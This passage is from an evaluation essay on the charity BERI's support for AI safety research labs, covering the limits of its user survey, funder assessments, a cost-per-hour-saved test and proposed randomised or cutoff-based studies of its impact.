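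The 35 and 54 percent are averages of each respondent's own percentage, so someone with two projects counts as much as someone with twenty, as BERI notes in a footnote. For example, if one professor had two projects, both impossible without BERI, and another had twenty, two of them impossible without it, their answers would be 100 and 10 percent. The average would be 55 percent, although only four of the 22 projects, or 18 percent, depended on BERI. If the heaviest users are also the most dependent, the average is instead too low. BERI didn't publish how many projects each respondent had, so outsiders can't correct for this.

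The 35 percent figure is also subject to chance because it comes from only 28 answers. If the 28 were a random sample of a large group of users, the figure could be off by up to about 18 percentage points in either direction. The error would be that large only if everyone answered either 0 or 100 percent.

The two main figures account for 89 percent of projects, so BERI's help presumably made no difference or got in the way on the other 11 percent. The respondents were therefore willing to admit that some of the help hadn't mattered, which makes their other answers a little more believable.

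### The people who didn't reply

The respondents weren't a random sample. BERI favored people it had helped recently, and 47 of the 58 had received help in 2021. It also included some people who had worked closely with it before then, but a professor who tried BERI once in 2019 and gave up was unlikely to be on the list.

Thirty of the 58 people didn't reply. Some were probably busy, but others may have had little to say because BERI had done little for them. The table shows how the averages change with different assumptions about these 30. It still counts every person equally.

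| Assumption about the 30 who didn't reply | Projects that would not have happened | Projects that BERI made possible or easier |
|---|---|---|
| Same as those who replied | 35% | 89% |
| Benefited half as much | 26% | 66% |
| Did not benefit at all | 17% | 43% |
| All their projects depended on BERI | 69% | 95% |

The 17 percent in the third row is 35 percent × 28/58. People who get a lot from a free service have more reason to answer its survey, so the true averages for this group probably lie between the first and third rows. Even the third row would be a respectable result for a small charity. But every row relies on the 28 respondents' own estimates of what would have happened without BERI.

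### What would have happened otherwise

BERI had no comparison group, such as similar labs that it didn't help. Respondents had to imagine a world without BERI and estimate percentages for it. They also knew BERI would read their answers and that they might want its help again. Anonymity reduces the pressure to be kind, though perhaps not by much when the charity knows most of its users personally.

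People can also overlook alternatives. In the second half of 2021, the researcher David Manheim was planning to work with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was unable to pay him. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $70,000 to continue his work on biological risks and policy and to set up his own organization in Israel (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*). If asked a month before the grant, he might reasonably have said that the work couldn't go ahead without Oxford's money. Some of the projects that BERI's users called impossible without its help might also have gone ahead by other means.

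When a project doesn't happen, its researchers can work on something else. If a professor can't get an engineer for an experiment and writes a theoretical paper instead, the loss is the difference in value between the two, which could be large or close to zero.

The 54 percent is also vague because BERI asked what share of projects it had sped up but not by how much. A project that would have started two days later counts the same as one that would have started a year later.

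### The comments

BERI also asked users what they liked and disliked. It published ten compliments and four answers about dislikes, after removing details that could identify people. It left out one other comment because it couldn't anonymize it.

One respondent wasn't sure they could have set up an organization without BERI, which had helped with "tricky operations issues". Another valued the help partly because it took very little of their administrative time. Five of the ten compliments were about the respondent's own contact at BERI. Until 2023 BERI had only one full-time core employee, so many of these were probably about Sawyer Bernath, who no longer runs the charity. That change alone could make the results of a survey today better or worse.

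Only two of the four answers about dislikes are complaints. Of the other two respondents, one wished there were more of BERI and the other couldn't think of anything. The first complaint was that BERI's advice is "generally 90% good but sometimes not", and that the respondent would sometimes have done better to follow their own intuition. This matters because a professor can easily tell whether BERI has paid an invoice but may not notice bad advice about a contract until much later.

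The second complaint came from someone who had left a supported organization. They no longer qualified for BERI's help and had to move their operations to another provider, probably when a new project most needed the support.

### Goals, funders and outside reviews

BERI's annual reports are qualitative summaries of its activities, according to its transparency page. The 2020 and 2021 reports ended with predictions about the following year. In January 2024 BERI added a list of goals, but it does not appear to have published how it did against them. Meeting the goals would mainly show that BERI plans well, because a charity can meet its targets for new collaborators without making any of them more productive.

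BERI's funders have mostly judged it in advance. Open Philanthropy explained its first grant by saying that BERI could plausibly help academic institutions besides CHAI. It renewed its general support with another $100,000 after a grant in January 2020, and has paid for BERI's work with other groups, including $59,400 for Anca Dragan's InterACT Laboratory. A donor who keeps giving has presumably heard good things, and Open Philanthropy could have asked the professors, but its grant pages give the purpose of the money and include no results. BERI's staff also reviewed at least two of those pages before publication.

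The Long-Term Future Fund has been more candid. In late 2021 it gave BERI $250,000 to pay an engineer for a year to build the software library for Seldonian algorithms under Professor Philip Thomas. Evan Hubinger, who assessed the application, liked the general approach more than the existing algorithms, and his biggest doubt was that Thomas had very little experience of hiring and managing engineers. Bergal and colleagues report that Hubinger and BERI had both given Thomas some help with this, and that Hubinger hoped good work would follow. If BERI can teach a professor to manage an engineer, that may be worth more than a quick contract, but Hubinger was writing before there was any work to assess.

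Grants like these aren't necessarily based on explicit numerical estimates. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) guessed, in a discussion of its April 2023 recommendations, that its managers make such estimates for 5 to 20 percent of grants. The fund has also made one passing judgment on finished work. It helped pay for Josh Jacobson's research on productivity and personal safety partly because he had worked with BERI on a related project that "seemed successful".

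Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of BERI's effect on research. Issa Rice noted in the *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which runs to 2018, that BERI had little outside coverage and that its own blog and reports were the main sources, and this is still largely true.

### Time saved

Even if BERI helps researchers, they may not produce more research, and any additional research may not make AI safer. The strongest evidence is on time saved. Most of the 28 respondents' projects went faster or took less effort, several comments mention speed, and the university procedures that BERI avoids take weeks. BERI very likely saves its regular users some time, but no public figure shows how many hours.

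A price for researchers' time makes it possible to work out how many hours BERI would need to save. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on that spring's grants, fund manager Adam Gleave priced an extra hour of work from a typical junior AI safety researcher. He would be very excited to buy one for $50, weakly favor it at $100, and lean against it at $200. He added that the right price could be four times higher or lower for a particular person.

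BERI reported $413,157 in management costs for 2024. If an hour of researchers' time is worth $100, BERI would have to save them about 4,130 hours a year to justify that sum. Across 37 groups, that is 112 hours per group, or a little over two hours a week. If an hour is worth $50, BERI would have to save each group more than four hours a week.

This test is rough because some of the management costs went to projects outside universities, and some staff time spent on labs may appear elsewhere in the accounts. It also leaves out wages and purchases, assuming the labs would have wanted to spend that money anyway. Two hours a week seems realistic for a lab that hires several people through BERI, but not for one that asks for a software subscription twice a year.

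### Research produced

The 35 percent figure comes closest to measuring research, but BERI asked about "projects", which can include workshops and websites as well as studies. An academic group's publication list does record research, but it doesn't show how much of that research resulted from BERI's help. For example, CHAI (2020), a progress report by BERI's first client, lists publications and covers student training and CHAI's influence on other researchers, but CHAI also had its own staff, students and grants.

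Tracing particular pieces of work would be more informative. The Seldonian library is a good candidate because the engineer's whole job was to build it. The code's history would show what the engineer wrote, and Thomas could say whether a student would have written it without the engineer. Tracing a paper whose typesetting BERI paid for would be pointless.

### Effect on AI safety

There is no evidence on this outcome for BERI. There is some evidence about the groups it supports, but it concerns the researchers' ideas and policy work. For example, *Existential Risk*, a case study the University of Cambridge submitted to Britain's 2021 research assessment, describes how the university's researchers built a field and influenced policy. The research behind the case study began in 2012, five years before BERI existed, so BERI can't have been responsible for all of it.

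Saving a researcher time makes AI safer only if the researcher spends that time on useful work, the work succeeds, and the people who build or regulate AI act on it. In its 2017 proposal, BERI treated satisfied collaborators as a useful sign of success "to the extent that we trust our choice of collaborators". That is reasonable for a support charity, but it means the case for BERI's effect on safety depends almost entirely on how good its chosen labs are.

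### A better test

The easiest way to improve this evidence would be to use the log of requests that BERI planned in 2017, which was to include its reasons for refusals and possibly estimates of the hours it saved. BERI could identify requests it refused only because its staff were too busy, then ask the researchers six months later whether their projects had gone ahead. If 80 percent had, the survey's 35 percent would look too high. The comparison would be imperfect because BERI probably refuses the least urgent requests first, but researchers would be reporting what happened without BERI's help rather than guessing what would have happened.

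A stronger test would compare groups just above and just below the cutoff for selection. BERI would score each applicant before deciding how many it could take. If it had room for 20, the groups ranked 16th to 20th should be much like those ranked 21st to 25th, but only the higher-ranked five would get BERI's help. A later difference between them would be reasonable evidence of BERI's effect, as long as BERI didn't adjust the scores afterward to let in its favorites. Some rejected groups would find help elsewhere, so the comparison would measure how much BERI adds to what is already available, which is the more useful thing to know.

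The main difficulty is the small number of groups. With n groups on each side, and a standard deviation of s in whatever BERI measures, the smallest difference that a simple comparison would detect four times out of five is roughly

2.8 × s × √(2/n)

Suppose the hours that labs lose to administration each month have a standard deviation of eight. A comparison with ten groups on each side could reliably detect only a difference of about ten hours a month, and one with 40 on each side could detect about five. To reach 40 on each side, BERI would need to combine several rounds, perhaps with another charity such as Epistea.

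A lottery would be better still. BERI could accept the clearly strong applicants, reject the clearly unsuitable ones and draw lots among those it can't tell apart. Or it could promise help to all of the middle group and draw lots to decide who starts now and who starts in six months. BERI has only a handful of core staff, so it may have to make some groups wait anyway. The delayed start would work for measuring time saved, but six months is too short to show much about the effect on papers.

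Each group could record its administrative hours for one week every quarter and report how long its hires and purchases took. After two or three years, outside researchers could rate each group's papers and software without knowing which groups had received help. If 80 groups each spent two hours on the surveys and BERI paid them $100 an hour, the payments would total $16,000, not counting the time of the raters and the person running the study. A donor should fund the study, and someone outside BERI should analyze the results.

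The result would apply to borderline groups, which BERI could have either accepted or rejected. It would be much weaker evidence about CHAI, which BERI has supported since its first months. A long-supported lab could gain more than a newcomer because it knows what to ask for, or less because it has its own money and staff.
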